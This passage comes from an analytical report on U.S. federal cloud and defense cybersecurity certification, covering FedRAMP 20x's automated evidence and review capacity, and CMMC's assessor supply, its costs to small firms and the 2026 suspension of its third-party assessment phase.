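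If only eight people were reviewing files in 2024, assigning the rest of the staff to reviews could explain the higher output without any loss of scrutiny. If 20 were, the reviews must have become quicker or the files easier to review. FedRAMP has said that it changed the purpose of the final review, so at least some of the gain probably came from that change.

### How 20x works

Under Rev5, a provider explains in writing how it meets each security requirement. Under 20x, it has to measure whether its system achieves a set of security outcomes, which FedRAMP calls key security indicators. For Harrow, the process would go roughly like this:

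1. Harrow identifies the parts of its service that can directly affect customers' information. Only these are in scope.
2. It sets up automated checks that test its running system against the indicators.
3. The checks produce machine-readable evidence, meaning data in a fixed format that other software can process. Harrow shares it through an online "trust center" that FedRAMP and agencies can consult.
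4. An assessor, whom Harrow still hires, verifies that the checks work and that the results support Harrow's claims.
5. FedRAMP's staff review the evidence and decide whether to certify the service.
6. The checks keep running afterward, so agencies can see whether the results get worse.

Harrow does not need an agency sponsor. According to *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Continuum GRC, only Class D, which is for the most sensitive data, still requires one.

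FedRAMP's newer standard requires providers to look for software vulnerabilities continually and in more depth than traditional scans did, and to deal with high-risk ones faster. Suppose Harrow must scan all of its servers every day and fix any serious vulnerability within seven days. (The limits and results here are invented.) Each night, a program compares Harrow's list of 200 servers with the scanner's log, then looks up when the scanner first found each vulnerability that is still open.

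| Check | Required | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers scanned in the past day | 200 | 196 | Fail |
| Age of the oldest serious weakness | 7 days at most | 11 days | Fail |
| Time since the checks last ran | 24 hours at most | 6 hours | Pass |

In a Rev5 file, Harrow might have written that it scans its servers regularly and fixes problems on schedule. The assessor would have tested that claim during the assessment, but the four missed servers might not have been discovered until much later. Here an agency can see them the next morning.

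The check depends on the list of servers, though. If Harrow left ten servers off the list, the program would find the 200 that were on it and report a pass. The assessor still has to look for the missing ten. Likewise, automated tests of every connection between GCC High's servers could have answered the reviewers' questions about encryption better than a diagram, but only if Microsoft knew where all the connections were.

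Automation did not remove the need for reviewers either. The first pilot, for low-risk services, drew 26 complete applications in under three months. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* explains that staff finished reviewing only 13 of them during the pilot because of unexpected demand and then the government shutdown. FedRAMP limited a second pilot, for moderate-risk services, to companies that had passed the first pilot, prioritized AI services, and a few kinds of compliance tool. The second pilot had 14 qualifying applications, and FedRAMP granted the first authorizations in March 2026.

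20x opened to providers in general over the summer of 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported where it stood on November 3:

| Class | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A (entry level) | 7 | None |
| B (low) | None | 12 |
| C (moderate) | 1 | 14 |
| D (high) | None | None |

The one full Class C certification went to the AI search company Perplexity. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, slightly more than were in the 2024 backlog. Many may still be preparing their evidence rather than waiting for review, but FedRAMP will have to review them with far fewer people than it had in 2024.

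Ending the sponsor requirement should stop agencies from waiting for one another. FedRAMP (2026) also proposed a temporary path under Rev5, the older route, for providers that had unexpectedly lost their sponsors in 2025. The *FedRAMP 20x Roadmap*, a guide from Secureframe, another compliance company, gives August 10, 2026 as the path's opening date. Without a sponsor, however, no agency has reviewed the file before FedRAMP does, so a mistake by FedRAMP's reviewers matters more.

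### Whether speed cost depth

FedRAMP had about $24 million in fiscal 2024. It expected about $22 million for 2025, but that fell to about $11 million partway through the year. For 2026 it had about $10 million. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had made the program an early target. FedRAMP ended fiscal 2025 with 28 people and hoped to reach 43 in 2026, though a federal hiring freeze was an obstacle. It called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk.

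Dividing each year's budget by its authorizations gives about $490,000 per service in fiscal 2024 and $76,000 in fiscal 2025. This exaggerates the drop in review effort, since the earlier budget also had to pay for other projects, and FedRAMP had invested millions in a central data platform. Even so, with spending per authorization down more than 80%, reviews were unlikely to be as thorough as before.

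Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. GSA said the smaller role was intended, and that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to ensure agencies have enough information to decide. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's expectation, in a July 2024 memo, that FedRAMP would have the expertise to check providers' claims itself. In late 2025, FedRAMP was still citing that memo as the basis for its reforms.

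GSA's position makes sense in principle, because agencies know best what data they will put into a service and how much harm a leak would do. But they must presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP file is adequate, and many are poorly placed to check. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in June 2026 GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services. Veterans Affairs already had experience in this work, having sponsored 27 services between 2020 and 2022, more than most of the other agencies in GAO's earlier study.

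FedRAMP argues that the old reviews were a poor measure of security. A document can describe a control that doesn't work. Automated checks test the system itself and can run every day. The old process may also have made agencies less safe. According to FedRAMP, its requirements pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones, and slow approval of changes kept agencies on older software.

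This is a good argument for 20x, but it doesn't apply to most of the services FedRAMP approved in fiscal 2025. The 131 Rev5 services still relied on written documents, which FedRAMP's staff examined under the lighter standard without the automated evidence that was supposed to make up for the reduced review.

FedRAMP has run at least one practical test of certified providers. In July 2026 it sent them urgent messages to see whether they would answer, and it reported that the vast majority responded quickly and effectively. Prompt responses matter in an emergency, but they don't show that a provider's product is secure.

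FedRAMP approved too few services in fiscal 2024 and 2025 for a count of later security failures to show reliably whether the faster reviews missed more. Suppose the share with a serious flaw doubled, from 10% of the 49 services approved in fiscal 2024 to 20% of the 144 approved in fiscal 2025. A standard statistical test would miss that change more than half the time, even if every flaw eventually came to light.

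A second review of the same files would be more informative. FedRAMP could pick 30 of the 131 Rev5 files at random, mix them with files from fiscal 2024, remove the dates and ask experienced reviewers to apply the older standard to all of them. If serious gaps were much more common in the newer files, the faster reviews had been less thorough. For 20x, outside testers would need access to the running systems to look for servers and weaknesses that the automated checks missed. FedRAMP could also publish how many hours its staff spend on each file and how many files they send back or refuse.

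Some of the necessary data is now public. According to FedRAMP's log of changes, the Marketplace has shown each product's certification history since July 2026, along with whether the product is under a corrective action plan. But the same update removed the public figures on how many agencies reuse an authorization. FedRAMP says agencies already use the 20x pilot services widely, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this.

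## Whether CMMC had enough assessors

FedRAMP cleared its queue partly by moving its own staff onto the backlog. The Pentagon could not have done the same for CMMC Level 2, because private firms would carry out the assessments and grant the certificates. Its plan needed enough of those firms by November 10, 2026, when many contracts were due to start requiring outside assessments. Some companies in the industry warned of a severe shortage, while others calculated that assessors were using less than a tenth of their capacity.

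### How a firm becomes an assessor

In November 2020 the Pentagon gave The Cyber AB, the nonprofit accreditation body, a "no-cost contract" to authorize assessment firms. The Cyber AB charges the firms fees instead, which saves public money but means it loses income whenever it removes a firm.

A firm must meet 12 requirements, and The Cyber AB checks ten of them. The firm applies, pays a fee, passes a background check and a review of foreign ownership, and sits for an interview. It then signs an agreement and a code of conduct, pays a second fee, proves it has insurance, and sets up an appeals process. It also needs a certified assessor and a quality control lead, on staff or under contract.

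The Pentagon handles the other two: a background check on the people behind the firm and a full Level 2 assessment of the firm's own network, which the firm fails if it misses a single requirement. One firm applying to become an assessor was assessed in December 2022 and fell short on 23 of the 110 requirements. One of those 23 depends on risk assessments, which the firm had never carried out.

Individuals qualify separately from firms. They train and pass exams to become certified professionals, who can help on an assessment, and then do the same again to become certified assessors. Assessors can make the final decisions on compliance, according to ISACA, the professional association that took over this certification in 2026. To lead a team, an assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. The Cyber AB lets assessors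 work with as many firms as they like, so the number of assessors is a better guide to capacity than the number of firms.

The code of conduct tells firms to avoid actual and apparent conflicts of interest. A firm may give Harrow a practice assessment before the official one, but Elevate's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the practice assessment may not include any advice. The firm can tell Harrow that its access controls fail, but Harrow has to hire someone else for advice on fixing them. The rule keeps assessors from assessing the results of their own advice, but the firm still has a reason to please Harrow because it can sell Harrow both assessments.

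### What the inspector general found

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) tested whether anyone enforced the 12 requirements. The auditors read the application files of 11 of the 48 firms that The Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. Ten requirements were in order, but the auditors found three problems with the other two:

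- The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct for two firms. Its chief executive said the papers might have gone missing during a change of computer systems. Without them, The Cyber AB could not enforce the penalty for breaking the code, which is loss of authorization.
- It had not verified that the quality control leads at four firms were certified. It did not think they needed technical skills, and Pentagon officials had told it about the requirement but never put it in writing.
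- It had not adequately checked that any of the 11 firms had both of the specialists they needed. If a firm said that a specialist was on its staff, The Cyber AB asked for a work email address and accepted it if the format matched the firm's other addresses. An address can stay active after its owner leaves, and it doesn't show what job the owner does.

The auditors also watched the Pentagon's assessment center inspect three candidate firms. They agreed with nearly all of its findings but concluded that two of the firms should have failed, both over a requirement to disable inactive accounts. The center disputed one case but later conceded the other, in which the firm had set no time limit for disabling inactive accounts. That firm had only two employees, so the practical risk was small. Because firms can be that small, the number of firms is a poor measure of capacity.

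These findings are about verification and don't show that any assessor was incompetent. Eleven firms is a small sample, and the Pentagon told the auditors that every firm would need a new authorization before it could assess contractors under the final rule. But five of the audit's ten recommendations were still unresolved when it came out. The most important was that the Pentagon itself check the whole authorization process. The Pentagon preferred to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, which The Cyber AB did not have to meet until December 2026 at the earliest, a month after outside assessments were due to become mandatory.

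### No plan for a shortage

According to GAO, CMMC had 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and 290 of the assessors were qualified to lead a team. Another 14 firms had passed the Pentagon's inspection and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for the inspection. Elevate counted 547 applicants in February 2026, so most were probably still far from ready.

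The Pentagon had not worked out what it would do if there were too few assessors. Officials told GAO that the size of the private market was outside their control, and that they hadn't known they were supposed to document such risks. They planned to rely on waivers. A January 2025 memo let senior acquisition officials waive all or part of the assessment requirement.

GAO objected that the memo ruled out waivers for work that only contractors with security clearances could do, so those contractors' suppliers would still need certificates even if no assessor was available. It also objected that granting many waivers would undermine the program's purpose of verifying contractors' claims. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks.

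### The capacity sum

In its replies to public comments, DoD (2024) estimated that contractors would need 76,598 Level 2 certifications over seven years, or 10,942 a year. One commenter divided the total by three instead, because a certificate lasts three years, and got 25,533 a year. DoD rejected this because its total covered seven years. DoD's average is correct if the 76,598 are assessments, including renewals. But if they are companies, each will need a new certificate every three years, and the commenter's figure is the yearly load once all of them are in the program.

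Every assessment needs a lead assessor, so multiplying the number of leads by the number of assessments each can lead in a year gives a simple estimate of capacity. Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers* (2026) puts the active work on one assessment at two to six weeks, so one or two assessments a month per lead is a reasonable range.

| Lead assessors | Yearly capacity at one a month each | Yearly capacity at two a month each |
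|---|---|---|
| 290 (GAO, December 2025) | 3,480 | 6,960 |
| 596 (June 2026) | 7,152 | 14,304 |

Using GAO's count, capacity falls well short of even the lower demand figure, which would have required each lead to complete about 38 assessments a year. GAO's count may be too low, since Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap January* reported 48 new leads since December, a 13% rise, which implies about 370 in December. At one assessment a month, 370 leads could still cover only about 40% of DoD's yearly average.

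The June figure comes from Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026). At two assessments a month each, those 596 leads could more than meet the average. But leads can't work alone, and Summit 7 assumes that each team also needs a second assessor and half the time of a third, who reviews the team's work. The 1,013 certified assessors in June would make about 405 such teams, enough for roughly 9,700 assessments a year. Summit 7 also assumes that half of the assessors are busy with other work, which cuts the total to about 4,900.

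The Pentagon, however, expected far fewer than 10,942 assessments in the first year. The 1,717 certificates issued by June 2026, eight months into the rollout, already exceeded its forecast for the whole first year by about 1,200, according to Summit 7, which implies a forecast of around 500. There were therefore easily enough assessors to meet the demand expected in the first year, but they would fall short as later phases brought in thousands of companies a year, unless their numbers kept growing.

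### Why some counts found plenty of room

ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck coming* (2026) reported that contractors earned 125 certificates in February 2026, 8% of the 1,496 that assessors had capacity for. ISI, which advises contractors on compliance, blamed their general lack of readiness. The 1,496 is exactly twice the 748 certified assessors that Elevate reported for that month, so ISI seems to have assumed that every assessor could complete two assessments a month alone. But a second certified assessor from outside the team has to review each assessment.

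Secureframe made the same calculation for March 2026, when there were 759 assessors and 178 new certificates. It treated the result as an unrealistic upper limit and added two other estimates. The last row below combines assumptions that Secureframe used separately.

| Assumptions | Possible assessments in March | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| All assessors work alone and complete two each | 1,518 | 12% |
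| All assessors work in teams of 2.5, and each team completes one | 304 | 59% |
| 40% of assessors are active, work alone and complete 1.5 each | 455 | 39% |
| 40% of assessors are active in teams of 2.5, and each team completes 1.5 | 182 | 98% |

Secureframe calls the 39% its best guess. That estimate accounts for assessors who spend their time on consulting or practice assessments, but omits the teams. With teams included, assessors had almost no time to spare in March. I would not put much weight on the 98% either, since the 40% is a guess.

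 Assessors may have been consulting because few contractors wanted an assessment, and in that case many could have switched back.

The monthly totals are better evidence of spare capacity because they don't depend on guesses about how assessors work. In January 2026, with 688 assessors, contractors earned 214 certificates. In February there were 60 more assessors but only 123 certificates. Some of January's certificates may have been left over from the December holidays, but the assessors could probably have done much more in February.

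That spare capacity was shrinking, although Summit 7 says the number of assessors was growing faster than the number of contractors ready for them. Monthly new certificates rose more than fourfold, from 65 in October 2025 to 279 in June 2026, while the number of assessors rose by 79%. Even June's record pace would produce only about 3,350 certificates a year, less than a third of DoD's average.

The Cyber AB's own counts show the same growth. Secureframe collected the first three rows from The Cyber AB's monthly meetings, and the last row comes from its letter to the Pentagon (The Cyber AB, 2026).

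| Date | Assessment firms | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 83 | 567 | 431 |
| January 2026 | 97 | 688 | 773 |
| March 2026 | 103 | 759 | 1,074 |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 |

In the same letter, The Cyber AB said the program was on course to have enough firms and assessors by the end of 2028, two years after outside assessments were due to become mandatory. The Cyber AB was arguing for the program's survival, so it had good reason to be optimistic.

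Reports of long waits, however, suggest that there were too few assessors. CyberSheath, another compliance company, wrote in late 2025 that firms were booking assessments six to nine months ahead. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, quoted experts who wanted more assessment firms to cut waits and prices. Summit 7, by contrast, said in July 2026 that assessment firms still had open slots. Both accounts could be true if some firms were full and others weren't, or if contractors booked far ahead to give themselves time to prepare. Most of these estimates come from companies that sell compliance help and can use either account to persuade contractors to start now.

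### How a deadline creates a shortage

A contractor might put off an assessment because it isn't ready, or because it is ready but no contract requires a certificate yet. The industry counts don't distinguish between these cases. Some evidence suggests that the best-prepared contractors went first. ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) shows that 269 of the 277 assessments completed by July 2025 (97%) were successful, whereas the inspector general's earlier audits had found problems at all 19 contractors examined. But lenient assessors could also explain the high pass rate.

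Waiting made sense for a company like Harrow. An early assessment would cost money before Harrow knew whether it would win any Army work, and the certificate's three-year term would start immediately. But each company that waits makes the later queue longer for everyone else.

Assessors can't save unused capacity for later, so if few contractors are willing to be assessed one year, there will be a shortage of assessors the next. Suppose assessors can complete 400 assessments a month, but only 200 contractors a month request one in the year before a deadline. That leaves 2,400 slots unused. If 4,800 contractors then apply at once when the deadline arrives, the last of them will wait a year, even though the number of assessors hasn't changed. If 2,400 of them had used the empty slots, the longest wait would have been six months.

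Late preparation makes this worse because contractors rushing to get ready need advice, and some of the people best able to give it are certified assessors. ISI says that the lack of readiness was already pushing assessors into advisory work and practice assessments. As a deadline approaches, demand for advice can draw assessors away from certification assessments when contractors need them most.

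The Pentagon's phased rollout would have spread out demand, since contractors would have needed certificates only as new contracts called for them, with full coverage in November 2028. But demand was already ahead of schedule. According to CSIS, large contractors were requiring Level 2 from suppliers whose work didn't involve CUI, and some Pentagon offices had started asking for outside assessments before Phase II.

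Assessment firms could have supplied better evidence of whether there were enough assessors than the number of certificates. If the firms had reported each month how many contractors asked for an assessment, and the dates those contractors requested and were given, the Pentagon could have seen a queue forming and spread out its deadlines.

The Pentagon suspended Phase II four months before it was due to start, mainly because of the cost to small firms, so the rush never came. CSIS thinks that going ahead might have required many waivers to keep purchases moving. With a waiver, Harrow could have won its Army contract without any outside assessor checking its network, which was the situation CMMC was supposed to end.

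## What CMMC cost small firms, and why its third-party phase was suspended

The Pentagon suspended the third-party phase of CMMC mainly because of its cost to small firms. Official estimates of that cost for a single firm include $31,000, $102,000 and $594,000. They differ widely because the lowest covers only an assessor, while the highest also covers the equipment, software and staff needed to secure a network. The suspension removed the need for an assessor but not the duty to secure the network, so it could save a firm only part of the total.

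### What each estimate counts

CSIS divides the cost of an outside Level 2 assessment into three parts. To hold the Army's maintenance records, Harrow would have to pay for:

- The assessment. This is the private assessor's fee.
- The evidence. Harrow may already close the accounts of employees who leave, but it has to write down its policy, gather records showing that it follows the policy, and have someone explain them to the assessor. It needs evidence for all 110 requirements.
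- The security itself. Harrow might need new login tools, encryption or a separate network for the Army's records. It would then pay every year for licenses, monitoring, repairs and training.

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment and affirmation, including about $31,000 for the assessor and about $71,000 for the company's own preparation and time. The estimate excludes the cost of the security itself because, as the Pentagon explains in its answers to common questions, the cost of meeting existing contract requirements doesn't count as a cost of CMMC. Contractors that hold CUI have had to meet those requirements since 2017, so the Pentagon assumed they already did, although its inspector general's audits had found otherwise.

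The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, estimated that the total cost of CMMC, including security, could reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself (SBA, 2026).

| Estimate for a small firm | Made by | Assessor's fee | Evidence | Security itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31,000 | Pentagon | Yes | No | No |
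| $102,000 | Pentagon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Up to $388,600 | SBA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Up to $593,800 | SBA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies that sell compliance help give figures closer to the Pentagon's. *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*, by PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to defense contractors, estimates $40,000 to $70,000 for consultants' time on documentation and $30,000 to $50,000 for the assessment. The total of $70,000 to $120,000 is consistent with the Pentagon's $102,000. *Three Ways to Fix CMMC For Small Businesses*, by the security consultancy Fractional CISO, estimates $30,000 to $75,000 for the assessor and $50,000 to $200,000 for the whole first year, including security. The Pentagon's $31,000 estimate for the assessment fee is near the bottom of both companies' ranges, so many firms would probably have paid more.

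SBA's $593,800 is about three times the top of Fractional CISO's range. SBA was describing how high costs can go, not typical costs, but it published no breakdown to check the figure against.

*Why "Free" Self-Assessment Costs $388,600* (2026), an analysis by another vendor, Overwatch Tools, points out that SBA's total is still very high even with no assessor to pay. By SBA's figures, about 65% of the maximum cost remains after the suspension.

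The remaining 35%, about $205,000, is twice what the Pentagon expected the whole assessment to cost. SBA's use of upper limits could explain the difference, but an outside assessment can also make a firm spend more on security. Suppose Harrow mistakenly believes that it meets all 110 requirements, and an assessor would find gaps that cost $150,000 to fix (an invented figure). If Harrow assesses itself, it still has to prepare evidence, but it avoids the assessor's fee of about $31,000 and the $150,000 in fixes. The suspension saves it about $181,000, but $150,000 of that would have paid for security that the Army's contract requires and the Army isn't getting.

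Much of the dispute over CMMC's cost is about how to count that $150,000. A firm that has held CUI for years was already obliged to spend the money, and CMMC only enforces that obligation, but for a firm that has never held CUI, it is a new cost of entering the defense market.

### The same cost at three sizes of firm

Many certification costs do not grow in proportion to a company's revenue. A firm with 100 times Harrow's revenue has more computers to secure, but it doesn't need 100 times as many written policies. For simplicity, the table uses the same cost for firms of every size, spread over the three years that a certificate lasts.

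| Yearly revenue | $102,000 total ($34,000 a year) | $594,000 total ($198,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.4% of revenue | 19.8% of revenue |
| $10 million | 0.34% | 2.0% |
| $100 million | 0.034% | 0.2% |

If each firm has a 10% profit margin, the smallest makes $100,000 a year in profit. The Pentagon's cost figure is about a third of that profit, and SBA's is nearly twice as large as the profit. The largest firm would lose at most 2% of its profit.

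The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A firm with $1 million in revenue may have only a handful of employees and is unlikely to need $594,000 of new security, while a firm with $100 million in revenue would probably need more. But if the smaller firm spent $102,000, the larger one would have to spend $10.2 million to bear the same burden relative to its revenue.

Comparing the cost of certification with total revenue can also understate the burden on a company that does little defense work. Suppose Harrow has revenue of $10 million a year, and the Army contract would bring in $500,000 of that at a 10% profit. Certification at $34,000 a year is only 0.34% of Harrow's revenue, but it is 68% of the $50,000 profit on the contract. If certification cost $198,000 a year, Harrow would lose $148,000 a year by taking the work. It could sensibly turn the Army down even though it could easily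 afford the certificate. The Pentagon says it wants more commercial companies of this kind as suppliers.

### Who pays, and when

Contractors can recover some of these costs from the government. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), Pentagon official Stacy Bostjanick said that contractors would pass on the cost and that program managers should prepare for higher bills. On that view, taxpayers would pay for much of CMMC, and contractors would bear less of the cost than estimated.

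How well a firm can recover its CMMC costs depends on the contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the firm's allowable expenses, which may include cybersecurity. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm has to build the expense into its bid and hope to win. Industry groups asked the Pentagon to state that firms could recover the cost of reassessment and recertification, but CSIS reports that the Pentagon declined.

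A firm with no defense contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete, with nobody to pass the cost on to. If Harrow expects to bid for one suitable contract during the life of its certificate, with a one-in-four chance of winning, it would need $408,000 in profit from that contract to break even on average on $102,000 of certification costs. A competitor that is already certified can bid without spending any more. It also has less reason to bid low if companies like Harrow stay away, so the government could pay more even on contracts where no small firm complains.

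The Pentagon's reason for leaving the cost of security out of its estimate is weakest for these firms. It is reasonable to expect a company that promised the security work in a 2018 contract to have done it by now, but Harrow has made no such promise.

### Requirements passed down to suppliers

Many small firms work for the Pentagon only through a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract and hires others to do part of the work. The Department of Defense's 2024 rule applies CMMC requirements to subcontractors at every tier, but only if they handle CUI or the less sensitive federal contract information. The Pentagon expected most small firms to need only Level 1, which involves no outside assessor.

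Prime contractors have often asked for Level 2 anyway, in case a supplier needs CUI later. A prime risks its own contract if CUI reaches a supplier without the right status, while the supplier pays most of the cost of getting that status. Suppose a prime has 50 suppliers and expects to share CUI with ten of them. It could study each supplier's work and might misjudge one, or it could demand an outside Level 2 certificate from all 50. Certifying the 40 that don't need it would cost about $4.1 million by the Pentagon's estimate. The prime might pay some of that later through higher prices, but it avoids the work of sorting its suppliers and the risk of a mistake.

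Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) describes how two prime contractors put pressure on suppliers before the suspension. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers that receive CUI to prove by July 30 that they had any certificate the Pentagon's contract required. It warned that those that couldn't qualify for Level 2 would be excluded from the program. In July, Lockheed Martin gave suppliers an incentive to reach Level 2 but didn't make it a condition of doing business. Suppliers with Level 2 status, including by self-assessment, could skip its risk survey and automatically receive a "Green" rating.

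L3Harris limited its demand to suppliers that handle CUI, but a supplier can't always tell whether it does. The government is supposed to mark CUI and tell contractors what to protect, but the inspector general's 2019 audit had already found contracting offices unsure about CUI themselves. SBA's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms in rulemaking, said uncertainty about CUI was small firms' "most frequently cited concern", according to Secureframe. It wanted the Pentagon to define the expected types of CUI, their markings and where the data would go before imposing CMMC requirements. Several trade groups agreed that poor marking leads the Pentagon and its primes to impose blanket requirements.

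Prime contractors could still set their own conditions after the July suspension. Three days later, Elbit Systems of America told suppliers to keep improving their security and to check with their buyer before canceling an outside assessment. A small supplier could therefore still have to pay for a certificate that the Pentagon no longer required.

### What the Pentagon suspended

On July 13, the Pentagon gave two main reasons for suspending the third-party phase. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the requirements imposed "prohibitive compliance costs" and drove small businesses away. She also said there were too few assessors for the November deadline. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of purchasing, argued that companies could not build weapons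 fast enough if they were "drowning in peacetime paperwork".

The Pentagon suspended the third-party phase as much for speed and growth as for fairness to small firms. In a memo quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026), Davies called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly. The Pentagon wanted new suppliers, but these firms have to pay for certification before earning anything.

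Officials gave assessors further reasons for the suspension that week. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, lists five, including undefined CUI, outdated standards and too much focus on compliance. The government is largely to blame for not defining CUI, and removing assessors doesn't fix that.

CMMC's high cost was known before July 2026. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, notes that a March 2025 White House agenda had listed CMMC among costly rules, at $42.26 billion. The administration finalized the contracting rule six months later anyway. SBA says the suspension followed months of talks with small firms, and that the pressure had caused many to leave defense work or consider leaving. In its announcement, SBA doesn't say how many left, or how many did so because of the assessment rather than the security requirements.

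SBA also warned that Phase II would have forced more than 120,000 small businesses through a system with only about 100 approved assessors (meaning assessment firms). The comparison makes the shortage look worse than it was, because many of those businesses would have needed only a self-assessment and the phased rollout would have spread the rest over time.

The order applied to current purchases as well as future ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments and for the Pentagon's own Level 3 assessments from open calls for bids "as soon as practicable". They had to make the same change to existing contracts either before using an option to extend them or at the next scheduled administrative update. Until further notice, they could require only Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessments,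 which they could not waive.

Most of a contractor's duties stayed in force:

- It still had to meet NIST SP 800-171 if it held CUI.
- It still had to assess itself and affirm its compliance every year, with the same legal risk if it knowingly lied.
- It still had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.
- The Pentagon could still send its own assessors, as it had done at 357 organizations by October 2024.

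Contractors could still buy an outside assessment. The Cyber AB kept training and examining assessors, and stressed that the Pentagon had paused only Phase II. A certificate could still help a firm win work from a prime contractor, but a firm that sold only to the Pentagon now had much less reason to pay for one.

### What contractors told the Pentagon

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the whole program. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that the task force drew on several Pentagon offices, SBA and the White House. Davies promised to publish its report but did not name its members. Among other tasks, it was to consider alternatives to third-party assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends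 CMMC Phase II* recounts that officials would not rule out canceling CMMC.

The Pentagon also asked the industry for comments by August 14 on seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy published. It asked firms what their five "most prohibitive" costs or burdens were, which security measures reduced risk most, which cost the most for the least benefit, and what changes would make CMMC cheaper. It did not ask whether outside assessors had found problems that self-assessments missed, so the answers were more likely to show what firms disliked about CMMC than what the government would lose without assessors.

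Davies later counted more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies said more than half favored the pause and "some level of reform". This is weak evidence that contractors wanted to end outside assessments. Responding was voluntary, and firms unhappy with the costs had more reason to write. Respondents could also want cheaper, clearer assessments and still want to keep them. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, asked the Pentagon to carry out the requirements better, not to postpone or weaken them.

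On October 26, 2026, Federal News Network reported that the responses undercut the Pentagon's reasons for the pause. The report, summarized in Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drew on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also cited the cost of outside assessments.

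These complaints support Davies's claim that small firms faced high costs. They give less support to the decision to suspend outside assessments, because software licenses and specialized systems are mostly security costs, which a firm still has to pay if it assesses itself. An outside assessor may demand more documentation, but a self-assessment also needs evidence. Hive Systems doesn't report how many respondents made each complaint, so its account doesn't show how important assessors' fees were. SBA's two totals, which the Pentagon itself cited, also suggest that most of the cost remains without an outside assessor.

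Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security". A certificate describes a contractor's network at one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. Another of Davies's complaints was that CMMC protects data but does little for factory machines, which an attacker could shut down without stealing any files. Both are real limits of CMMC, but suspending third-party assessments addresses neither, because a self-assessment also describes one moment and uses the same requirements.

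### Lowering the cost while keeping the check

CMMC's defenders mostly accept that it needs changes. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard now. The Cyber AB, in its reply to the Pentagon, called CMMC's private, market-based approach the opposite of bureaucracy, but supported cutting unnecessary costs, duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations by assessors.

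Assessment firms took a similar position. In its *CMMC RFI Response* (2026), Schellman asked the Pentagon to keep the program but require less repeated proof, reduce what assessments cover and remove an "all-or-nothing cliff". Under the 2024 rule, a contractor with some gaps can get a conditional status if it scores at least 80% and the gaps are of a permitted kind. It must then close them and pass a second check. A firm at 79% gets no conditional status, although its network may be almost as secure as that of a firm at 80%. Schellman and The Cyber AB both earn money from CMMC, so their support for keeping it is unsurprising, but some of the changes they accept would reduce the work that assessors can charge for.

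Having to prove compliance repeatedly is a particular burden for companies with several government customers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), from an association of commercial suppliers, argues that overlapping federal standards make it harder for small firms to sell to the government. That burden could grow, because in June 2026 the government proposed extending CUI requirements to nearly all federal contractors using revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, while CMMC still uses revision 2. Harrow could then have to meet revision 3 for the benefits agency and revision 2 for the Army. The civilian rule would rely on self-attestation, with no outside assessor.

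CSIS recommends helping small firms pay. The SBA could offer ten-year loans for one-time expenses, which firms would repay through their contract rates, and could forgive part of a loan if a firm met performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programs that cover CMMC preparation. A loan would help Harrow buy a new network, a one-time expense. It would help less with assessments, because Harrow would need three more before paying off a ten-year loan. A firm that never wins a contract would also still owe the loan, unless the lender forgives the debt.

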